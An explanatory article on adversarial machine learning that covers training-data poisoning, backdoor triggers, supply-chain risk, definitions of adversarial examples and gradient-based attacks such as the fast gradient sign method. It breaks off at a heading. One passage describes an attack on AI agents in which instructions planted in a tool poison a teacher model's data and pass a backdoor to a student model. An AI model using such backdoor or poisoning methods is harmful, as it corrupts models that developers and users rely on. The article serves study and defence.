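# Adversarial examples and the security of the training data supply chain

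## Two points of attack: the training data and the trained model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Engineers build such a system by choosing a learning procedure and supplying examples, from which the procedure derives the system's rules. This gives an outsider two ways to influence the system without breaking into any computer. In data poisoning, the attacker gets altered examples into the data before the system learns from them. In an evasion attack, the attacker gives the already trained system an adversarial example, an input designed to cause a mistake. In its taxonomy of the field, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates attacks at the training stage from those at the deployment stage, when the finished system is in use.

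Both kinds of attack are older than today's AI products. According to NIST, researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004, and the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Since then, developers have come to take training data from many outside parties. The people, organisations and systems that data passes through between its origin and a training run make up the data supply chain.

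### How a classifier learns

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, defines training data using the example of a program that reports whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The training data are the pictures from which the program learns the difference.

The computer receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The model is a mathematical function that turns this list into an output, here the probability that the picture shows a cat. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that set how strongly each part of the calculation counts. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the model's answers are useless at first.

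Training requires pictures with known answers, called labels. For each picture, the training program runs the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. If the label is "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At 0.9 the loss would be about 0.11, and at 0.2 about 1.61.

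The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter: the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is the parameter, L is the loss, ∂L/∂θ is the parameter's entry in the gradient, and η is the step size. Every training picture changes the parameters a little, and after many passes over the pictures the parameters settle at values that give a low loss on most pictures. The developer then tests the model on pictures held back from training, called testing data, and releases the parameters.

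A wrong label makes training move the model's score in the wrong direction. Suppose the model computes a score s for "cat" and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a picture labelled "cat", the loss changes with s at a rate of p − 1. For the same picture labelled "dog", the rate is p. If p is 0.6, the correct label gives a rate of −0.4, so training raises the cat score. The wrong label gives +0.6, so training lowers the score by 50% more than the correct label would have raised it. One mislabelled picture among ten thousand correct ones has almost no effect, because the others outweigh it. An attacker therefore needs either many mislabelled pictures or a few that train the model on a feature absent from the correct ones.

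### Changing the data, changing the input

The loss depends on the parameters, the picture and the label. A poisoning attacker changes training pictures or their labels and lets the developer's training program change the parameters. An evasion attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and changes one picture.

To poison the cat-and-dog classifier, the attacker must control some of the training records, by inserting new ones or modifying existing ones. Control over the labels helps, but clean-label poisoning works without it, because every altered picture keeps a label that looks correct. The attacker acts before or during training, possibly months before anyone uses the model, and need not be present when it errs. The attacker may want the classifier to do badly on all pictures, which ordinary testing tends to reveal, or to mistake one particular dog for a cat, which testing on other pictures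 would probably miss. Poisoning leaves altered records in the dataset and altered parameters in every copy of the model. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique for tracing misbehaviour in a deployed model back to the training samples responsible. An investigator can do this only if the developer has kept the training data or can reconstruct it.

An evasion attacker doesn't need access to the training data, but must control the input and usually needs some access to the model, from its full parameters to only the answers it returns. A typical evasion attack on the classifier changes the pixel values of a cat photograph so slightly that a person still sees a cat but the model classifies it as a dog, though definitions differ on whether the change must be small. The attacker acts after training and must supply an altered input each time he wants an error. The attack doesn't change the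 model's parameters, so other people's photographs get the same answers as before. The only trace is the altered input, if the operator stores it.

A backdoor combines the two. It is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. In the running example, the attacker puts a yellow square in the corner of some cat pictures and labels them "dog". The clean pictures contain no yellow square, so nothing in them contradicts the link between the square and "dog", and training strengthens it. The trained model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, and it passes its tests because the test pictures have no yellow square either. The attacker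 then adds the square to any picture he wants the model to misclassify. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

Security specialists distinguish the confidentiality of information from its integrity. Confidentiality means that information stays hidden from unauthorized people, so extracting a patient's scan from a medical model breaches it. Integrity means that information is trustworthy and unaltered. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad, defines integrity by how far data deserves trust, given its origin and history, and by whether anyone has changed it unexpectedly in transit. A photograph that an attacker altered before anyone collected it can arrive unchanged and still deserve no trust.

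NIST applies the word "integrity" to models as well as data. An attack violates a model's integrity if it makes the model work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. Under NIST's scheme, poisoning that only ruins a model is an attack on availability, even though it works by corrupting the data. The subject here is the integrity of the data and of the models that learn from it, not the extraction of secrets from models, which is a separate field.

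NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. But it also warns that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Both can be true because an attacker's access depends on where the training data comes from. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own transaction records gives outsiders few chances to poison the data this way, while a developer who trains on the public web gives some control of the training process to anyone who can publish there.

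### The path of one photograph

The table lists the steps that take a single cat picture from a website to a training run. The order varies between projects, and some skip a step, but at each step somebody can change the record.

| Step | What happens | Who can change the record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A photographer puts the picture on a website with a caption | The photographer, the site's staff, anyone with editing rights, whoever controls the web domain |
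| Collection | A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, copies the page | The crawl's operator, and the site, which can send the crawler a different page from the one visitors see |
| Curation | A curator selects the picture and publishes it in a dataset, as a stored copy or as a web address | The curator, contributors with upload rights, the host of the dataset |
| Download | A developer fetches the dataset | The host of the stored copy or, for a list of addresses, whoever controls each address that day |
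| Cleaning | Software removes duplicates and unwanted material, then crops and resizes the rest | The developer's engineers, the authors of the cleaning software |
| Labelling | A paid worker or another model marks the picture "cat" | The worker, the labelling contractor, whoever controls the labelling model |
| Storage and training | The training program reads the picture from a database | Insiders, intruders on the network, the authors of the training code |

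The earlier a change is made in this chain, the harder it is to find. If an engineer alters the picture in the developer's database, a colleague can compare it with earlier copies. But when the picture is altered at the source, everyone downstream copies the altered version and has nothing to compare it with. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes the same limit in cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from a file that change if the file changes. Hashes can confirm that a file matches what its publisher released, but they cannot reveal changes made before publication.

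An attacker's options also depend on who labels the data. If a dataset uses web captions as labels, whoever controls the page controls both the picture and its label. If the developer's own workers label the pictures later, that person controls only the picture and must use clean-label poisoning. In NIST's example from computer security, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects suspected malware, but antivirus software assigns the label.

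### Crawls, purchases, feedback and borrowed models

A web crawl has more authors than any other source of training data, and no curator can know who they all are. According to Sherman, the non-profit Common Crawl's repository holds over 250 billion web pages gathered over 18 years. The NSA rates crawled data as riskier than curated datasets because it has no trusted curators to notice malicious edits and no original curated version to check later copies against.

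Public datasets limit the choice of material and come from a named source. ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, has more than 14 million annotated images. But a respectable name on the download page can mislead. When a university hosts datasets, Sherman asks whether it produced them itself, whether it hosts them for others, and whether outsiders can upload whatever they like. A dataset that consists of web addresses can also change after publication, for instance when a domain expires and somebody else buys it. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) covers datasets for which an algorithm selects the images without human labels. It warns of a significant risk of poisoning when the images come from anonymous, unvetted sources, since nobody has checked either the supplier or the images.

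A buyer of training data has a contract and a supplier it can question or sue. But a supplier of animal photographs, for example, may have crawled the web for them and hired a contractor to label them. The buyer is then exposed to the same risks as if it had done this itself, and can see less of the process.

If the classifier's app lets users correct wrong answers after release, and the developer trains the next version on those corrections, every user can add to the training data. The NSA advises holding such feedback to the same security standards as the original training data. Systems that update themselves continuously are especially vulnerable, because an attacker can study the released model first and then send it material for its next update.

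Developers also train models on the output of other models. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) simulated an attack through this route on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Without touching the dataset, the attacker planted instructions in a part of the environment he controlled, such as a tool, where a powerful "teacher" model was recording examples of completed tasks. The teacher came across the instructions, and poisoned examples got through two rounds of filtering by other models and into the dataset used to train a smaller "student" model. The student picked up the backdoor but also completed significantly more tasks than the clean baseline, so a developer who judged the data by its results would have wanted to keep it. The attack would be awkward to carry out in practice, but it adds the teacher's whole working environment to the places where training data can be corrupted.

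Inherited models are the least visible source. Few developers train a model from scratch. Most take one that somebody else has pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. The builder of the cat-and-dog classifier might fine-tune on 5,000 of her own photographs and still inherit whatever the pretrained model learned from millions of strangers' pictures. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, and NIST lists attacks designed to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers.

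### What fifty sources do to the odds

Large models need more data than any one supplier has. NIST cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text to get the most from the computing power used to train it. Developers therefore add sources, and each new source adds a supplier who can fail, be bribed or let a website lapse.

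Suppose a developer uses 50 sources and each has a 1% chance of compromise, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 are clean is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 39%. For n sources with a chance p each, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Ten sources at 1% give about 10%, and a hundred give about 63%. The 1% is illustrative. Real sources differ widely, and an attacker with a choice will target the weakest.

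Independence is the weaker assumption. Fifty datasets may all draw on the same crawl, sit on the same hosting service or use the same labelling contractor, and Sherman lists such single points of failure among the dangers of the data supply chain. In the extreme case, the only possible point of compromise is a crawl that all 50 share, again with a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance of any compromise then falls from 39% to 1%, but a compromise reaches all 50 sources. The average number of compromised sources is 0.5 in both cases. A developer can hope to spot one bad source among 50 by comparing them, but the comparison won't reveal an alteration that all 50 share.

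The formula also depends on counting n accurately. A pretrained model appears as one source on a list of suppliers, but it brings with it all the sources used in its own training.

A compromised source does not always produce a compromised model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, warns that "any large dataset may contain adversarial content". For that content to affect a model, the developer has to download the altered records, the cleaning software has to let them through, the training program has to use them, and they have to push the parameters far enough in a consistent direction to leave a lasting effect. Suppose that one compromised source in ten leads to a compromised model (this figure, like the 1%, is invented). Each source then carries a 0.1% risk of compromising the model, and 50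 independent sources together carry a risk of 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.

How much that one-in-ten figure should change depends on the attacker's goal. According to NIST, ruining a model outright by flipping labels may require poisoning a large percentage of the training data, and a single source among 50 may not supply that much. A backdoor can require far less. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that whether poisoning works depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the dataset. If that holds generally, a developer who adds clean data to dilute a bad source gains little protection against backdoors and takes on the risk of every supplier of the extra data.

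## What counts as an adversarial example

### Origins of the term

People designed inputs to fool classifiers long before anyone called such inputs adversarial examples. A spammer's message has to get past a filter and still deliver an advertisement, so spammers misspell the words that filters associate with spam, or put the advertisement in an image drawn to escape automatic detection. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way, as long as it still runs and does its damage. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that spammers were evading filters decades before researchers studied small changes to images. Some defences came from observing real spam. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, for example, identified misspelling as a common trick and designed a detector that resisted it.

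*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". For every image they tried, the researchers could compute a barely visible change that made a neural network, a model built from layers of simple calculations, give a wrong answer. They had expected that such a small change to a photograph would not alter a good network's answer. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

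For Szegedy and colleagues, an adversarial example was a correctly classified image with an imperceptibly small change that made the classification wrong. The design of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, computed to cause errors, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

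According to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Biggio and colleagues had published a similar attack on neural networks slightly earlier in 2013. Goodfellow suggests that the subject took off then because, until about that year, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that an engineered one was of little interest. The research that followed had few links to the older work on spam and malware, and most of it kept the assumption that an attacker starts from a correctly classified input and changes it slightly.

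### Goodfellow's broader definition

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper, and later argued for a wider meaning. He defines them as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", wording he and several colleagues introduced in a 2017 OpenAI blog post.

This definition doesn't require a small change, or any change at all. Goodfellow's example is an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, for which a state-of-the-art vision model returned only the tag "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model.

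His relatives weren't sure it was an apple either, though that was their best guess. Their doubt doesn't matter for the definition, because Goodfellow measures a mistake against the correct answer, not human perception. People's labels may be the best available evidence of what a photograph shows, but people fall for optical illusions, and he would like to build models that are harder to fool than people.

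An input can count as an adversarial example even if the attack fails. If only successful attacks counted, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples, and nobody could use that rate to compare models.

Gilmer and colleagues adopt the definition and point out that, under it, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it. If a shopper had innocently taken the same photograph of the apple, it would have been an ordinary hard example. An investigator therefore can't always tell from the input alone whether it was an attack. The narrower definition is easier to apply, since anyone with the original, the altered copy and the model can check whether an input meets it.

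### Three criteria for a mistake

Both definitions depend on what counts as a mistake. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different criteria in the literature. Write f for the model, c for the truth, x for the original input and x' for the altered one. Each criterion compares the model's answer on the altered input, f(x'), with something else:

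- Prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x). The model's answer differs from the one it gave before.
- Corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x). The model's answer differs from the truth about the original.
- Error region: f(x') ≠ c(x'). The model's answer differs from the truth about the altered input.

An example with a single number as input shows how they differ. Suppose water is contaminated when the concentration of some chemical is above 0.5, so the correct output is 1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model has learned a slightly wrong threshold and outputs 1 only above 0.6.

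| x | x' | f(x) | f(x') | c(x) | c(x') | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

If an attacker raises the concentration from 0.45 to 0.55, the water becomes contaminated but the model still classifies it as safe. This is a real error, but it counts as a successful attack only under the error-region criterion. If the attacker instead raises the concentration to 0.65, the model correctly reports contamination, yet the attack counts as successful under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria.

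The model is wrong about the water sample at 0.55, so the sample meets the corrupted-instance and error-region criteria without being altered. Raising the value to 0.65 makes the model's answer correct, but this change still counts as a successful attack under the prediction-change criterion.

The choice of definition also changes the measured vulnerability of the same model to the same attacker. Suppose that samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker may move each by at most 0.05, a limit called the perturbation budget and usually written ε. The attacker can reach an error from any sample between 0.45 and 0.65, which is 20% of them. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the attack succeeds for samples between 0.5 and 0.65, or 15%. Under the prediction-change definition, it succeeds for samples between 0.55 and 0.65, or 10%.

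Diochnos and colleagues found larger gaps in models that check a list of required features. For example, suppose the inputs are random bits and the correct answer is 1 when three particular bits are all 1, but the model requires those three and 17 more. By their formulas, changing the model's answer takes about ten altered bits on average, because about half of the 20 required bits start at 0. Causing an error takes at most four. The attacker typically only has to set the three bits that matter to 1, and the model still outputs 0 because some of the other 17 are 0. A researcher who measured prediction change would think this model is at least twice as robust as it is.

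They recommend the error-region criterion as the default, partly because of how it treats a perfect model. If the model f is identical to the true labeling function c, it can't misclassify any altered input. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria, the same model can still count as highly vulnerable, because its answer correctly changes when an attacker moves an input across the true boundary.

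### When the criteria agree, and why researchers rarely use the best one

All three criteria agree when two conditions hold. If the model classifies the original correctly, f(x) = c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the alteration leaves the true label unchanged, c(x) = c(x'), so corrupted instance and error region are the same test. A correctly classified photograph of a cat, altered so slightly that it still plainly shows a cat, meets both conditions, which is why image researchers could work for years without saying which criterion they were using.

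The second condition often fails for text. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) discusses an attack on a translation model that altered a sentence about a toddler cooking so that it mentioned a dog sitting. The German output then contained the words for a sitting dog, as the attacker wanted, but it was also a correct translation of the altered sentence. In another case, adding two words, one of them "cheesy", changed a model's classification of a film review from favourable to unfavourable, but may also have made the review itself unfavourable.

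The error-region criterion would settle these cases, but to apply it a researcher needs to know c(x'), the true label of the new input the attack created. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that such labels are usually unavailable and use the corrupted-instance criterion instead. Asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. Malware is an exception, as Henderson and colleagues point out, because a disguised malicious program is still malicious, so the researcher already knows its label.

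For images, researchers get around the problem by giving x' the label of x. They limit alterations to a budget small enough that, they assume, a 4 remains a 4. Goodfellow stresses that the budget is meant to preserve the class, and he calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes imperceptible. He wants the budget to be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers more of the inputs an attacker might send.

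### Measuring the size of a change

A budget requires a measure of distance, and researchers usually use a norm of the changes to individual pixels. Four norms are common. L0 is the number of pixels that changed, L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L∞ is the size of the largest change to any one pixel.

The choice of norm matters because a harmless change can be larger under a given norm than a change that turns one digit into another. Goodfellow compared a noisy copy of an MNIST digit with the most similar pairs of different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The table gives three of his comparisons.

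| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 and the same 4 with random noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.80 | 0.30 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by L∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |

An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn some 4s into 9s, and the copied label would then be wrong. An L∞ budget of 0.30 avoids this, because the noise changes no pixel by more than that, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart in L∞. An attacker with a small L∞ budget can't erase or draw a stroke by concentrating changes on a few pixels. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 do better in other examples and that he mainly wants to discourage L2.

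None of these norms measures what people notice. Few viewers will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images the shift is large in every norm, because pixels change greatly wherever a dark area meets a bright one. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images that are all equally far from the same original in L2, yet some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. Changing the budget can't fix this. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to suspect one.

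A model can therefore resist every change within its budget and still fail on inputs that a person would read correctly. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within an L∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, the model's robustness fell to 0%, though the digits remained readable. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

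### Adversarial images shown to people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject both requiring adversarial examples to be imperceptible to people and defining them as inputs on which a model disagrees with people. Either choice would by definition make it impossible to create one for a person. The researchers test whether images designed to fool models also mislead people who see them only briefly.

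They recruited 38 people and used photographs from ImageNet in three groups: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They designed the alterations by attacking ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer to some of them that imitated the eye's blurred vision away from the centre. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast patterns that cut short the viewer's processing of the image. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

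The photographs appeared in four versions. The first was unaltered. In the second, the experimenters changed each pixel by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels to push the classifiers towards the wrong one of two answers. Viewers could notice a change of this size, but it was too small to alter what the picture showed. The third version, a control, used the same alteration flipped upside down, which degraded the image about as much but no longer lined up with the objects in it. In the fourth, neither answer was correct. For example, viewers had to choose "dog" or "cat" for a picture of an aeroplane altered by up to 40 levels towards one of them.

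When there was no right answer, viewers chose the class that the alteration favoured more often than chance in all three groups. When there was one, they made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the unaltered ones. The comparison with the flipped control is the most informative, because it separates the effect of the alteration's design from that of mere damage to the picture. Average accuracy was lower on the adversarial version than on this control, with p below 0.001 for pets and vegetables and p = 0.05 for spiders and snakes (p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alterations had no such effect). But only some individuals followed the average, with about two-thirds less accurate on the adversarial version (22 of 35 people with pets, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables).

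This is good evidence that the alterations affect features that human vision also uses, but not that they would fool someone looking at a photograph in the ordinary way. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original class, and Elsayed and colleagues relied on this to show that the alterations hadn't changed the correct answer. An experiment meant to fool such viewers would need another way to establish the correct answer.

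### What real attackers can submit

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticise research on defences. Dozens of papers cited security as the reason for protecting models against small changes, but hardly any identified an attacker who would be limited to such changes. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what each can submit.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could detect | No convincing case found |
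| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to escape copyright detection |
| Anything that a human observer would accept as genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

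People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed and will put up with an obviously cropped picture. A subtle change can still help an attacker, since he may be able to deny what he did or use the trick for longer before anyone notices. But if a subtle change doesn't work, he can try a crude one.

The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

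An attacker may only need to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against small changes make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a defence raises that rate from 2% to 5%. An attacker who tries 30 ordinary inputs then has a 79% chance of finding at least one error, up from 45%. On ImageNet, one defended model made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. That threshold assumes the attack used in the test.

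### The case for studying small changes

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, agrees that the small-change test is a toy problem but defends it as basic research. The copied labels make it easy to run and score. It is also very hard to pass, which is surprising for such a simple test, and it exposes models that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. He compares them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

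He also disagrees with his co-authors about which errors matter for security. A natural error may be hard to find and of little use to an attacker, but an attacker who can compute small changes can produce errors reliably, often repeat them, and sometimes use them against several models.

The small-change test also has a logical justification. An attacker who can change an input freely can choose a small change, so a model that fails the test isn't safe against him. Passing the test shows much less. Goodfellow had hoped that solutions to this toy problem would also work outside it, but the best defences came from optimising the test score directly, and they didn't generalise to other kinds of change.

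Theoretical work also links small changes to ordinary errors. For inputs of 10,000 random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that an attacker who can change about 117 bits can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. They acknowledge that random bits are nothing like photographs or speech, so the figure doesn't apply to real systems. But the result shows that, for some kinds of data, if a model makes even a few errors, a large share of its inputs are close to one.

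Researchers can also use small changes to check a model's reliability where nobody expects an attack. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) tested a model meant to help hospitals choose suitable radiation doses by judging how visible small objects are in CT scans. Imperceptible changes altered the model's confidence score in up to 75% of cases.

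### Current usage

Recent papers mostly keep the small-change definition. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, call it the most intuitive and widely accepted one. Their formal version requires that the model classifies x correctly, that x' lies within ε of x under a chosen norm, and that the model's answer on x' differs from the label of x. This is the corrupted-instance criterion with the added requirement that the model classifies x correctly. They see a difficulty when the model gets the original input wrong and a neighbouring input right, because the original then looks like an adversarial example of its neighbour.

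Balli and colleagues describe adversarial examples as small, often imperceptible modifications of correctly classified data. Their formal condition, however, is that the prediction changes, and they add that in many applications human judgement of the image must stay the same. If the model had originally scored a scan wrongly, the formal condition would count a change to the right score as a successful attack, as when the water sample moved from 0.55 to 0.65.

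Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013, but NIST also applies it to the 2004 attacks on spam filters. NIST and Goodfellow use the term for inputs supplied after training, though some official guidance also uses it for material placed in training data.

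## Computing an adversarial image from a model's gradients

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and uses them to calculate how each pixel of a picture affects the model's answer. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, but the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards through the network's layers and takes a similar amount of computation for either gradient.

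In this example, a classifier correctly labels a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale photograph as "cat". Its other possible labels include "dog" and "truck". The photograph, x, is a list of 10,000 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its correct label is y. Adding a list of pixel changes, δ, gives the altered photograph x + δ.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "truck", and usually needs a larger change to the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports the difference on ImageNet for the attack it introduces. The average L2 change was 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 when the target class was chosen at random, and 2.22 when the target was the least likely class.

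### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest image that the model would put in a chosen class t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 size of the change and f(x + δ) is the model's answer. The condition f(x + δ) = t is hard to work with, because the answer remains "cat" while the pixels change and then suddenly becomes "truck". Nothing in it tells a search procedure which way to go. The researchers therefore replaced it with the loss, which changes gradually:

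minimise c × |δ| + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

L(x + δ, t) is the loss the model would have if "truck" were the correct label, so it falls as the probability of "truck" rises. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises the size of the change. If c is too high, the search barely alters the photograph and the model still classifies it as a cat; if c is too low, the search alters the photograph more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c, and for each one ran L-BFGS, an optimisation procedure that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves. This would find the smallest possible change if the loss were bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss has many separate dips, so the result is only an approximation.

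The method also needed a long calculation for each image, so it was too slow to use during training, which may involve millions of images.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

x' = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

θ is the model's parameters, and ε is the perturbation budget under the L∞ norm, the most that any one pixel may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. If the entries for three pixels are +0.5, −0.0002 and +0.03, the attacker changes those pixels by +ε, −ε and +ε. Even the pixel with the tiny entry changes by the full amount, because the L∞ norm limits each pixel separately. This version is untargeted, since it raises the loss for "cat" without favouring another answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the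 loss for "truck" and subtracts the step instead.

The attack is faster than earlier ones because it needs only one gradient. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A budget of 0.25 is large for a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

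### Ten thousand small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too close to linear, and they derived the method from this explanation. Earlier researchers had suspected that the networks were too irregular.

Suppose the classifier is linear and computes its cat score by multiplying each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels. He darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. A score of 0.4 (a cat probability of 0.60) would fall to −0.6 (a probability of 0.35).

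Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because about half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of 10,000 random changes of ±0.0001 is typically about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, which moves the cat probability by about 0.002. With n inputs, the attacker's changes move the score about √n times as far as random noise does, which is 100 times as far here.

For a linear model, the largest possible change in the score is ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs. With ε fixed, this total can keep growing as the picture gets bigger, even if the weights shrink. With a million inputs, weights of 0.001 and the same ε, the aligned changes move the score by 10, while random ones still move it by about 0.01.

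The calculation explains why designed changes succeed where much larger random ones fail, and several experiments fit it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial changes within a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues had found that a linear digit classifier was about as easy to fool as networks with hidden layers (average changes of 0.062, against 0.058 and 0.065). Forcing the linear classifier's weights to be very small raised the change needed to fool it to 0.14, but also raised its error rate on ordinary images from 7.4% to 20%. Networks trained on digits with random noise gained no useful protection and still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast-gradient examples.

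But the calculation doesn't show that moving the score by 1.0 is enough to change the model's answer. It wouldn't be enough if cat photographs typically scored 50. Real differences between cats and trucks also add up over thousands of pixels, so a full explanation has to include the reason training leaves ordinary pictures so close to a wrong answer.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Carlini and Wagner measured how the score for the target class changed along a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, the change was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Many networks are made up of exactly linear pieces that meet at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)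 found that the original image and its fast-gradient version lie on different pieces, with more creases between them than in a random direction. This rules out the literal form of the linear explanation, in which both images lie on one piece. It is compatible with the correlation, because a path with many slight bends can still be almost straight.

### Projected gradient descent

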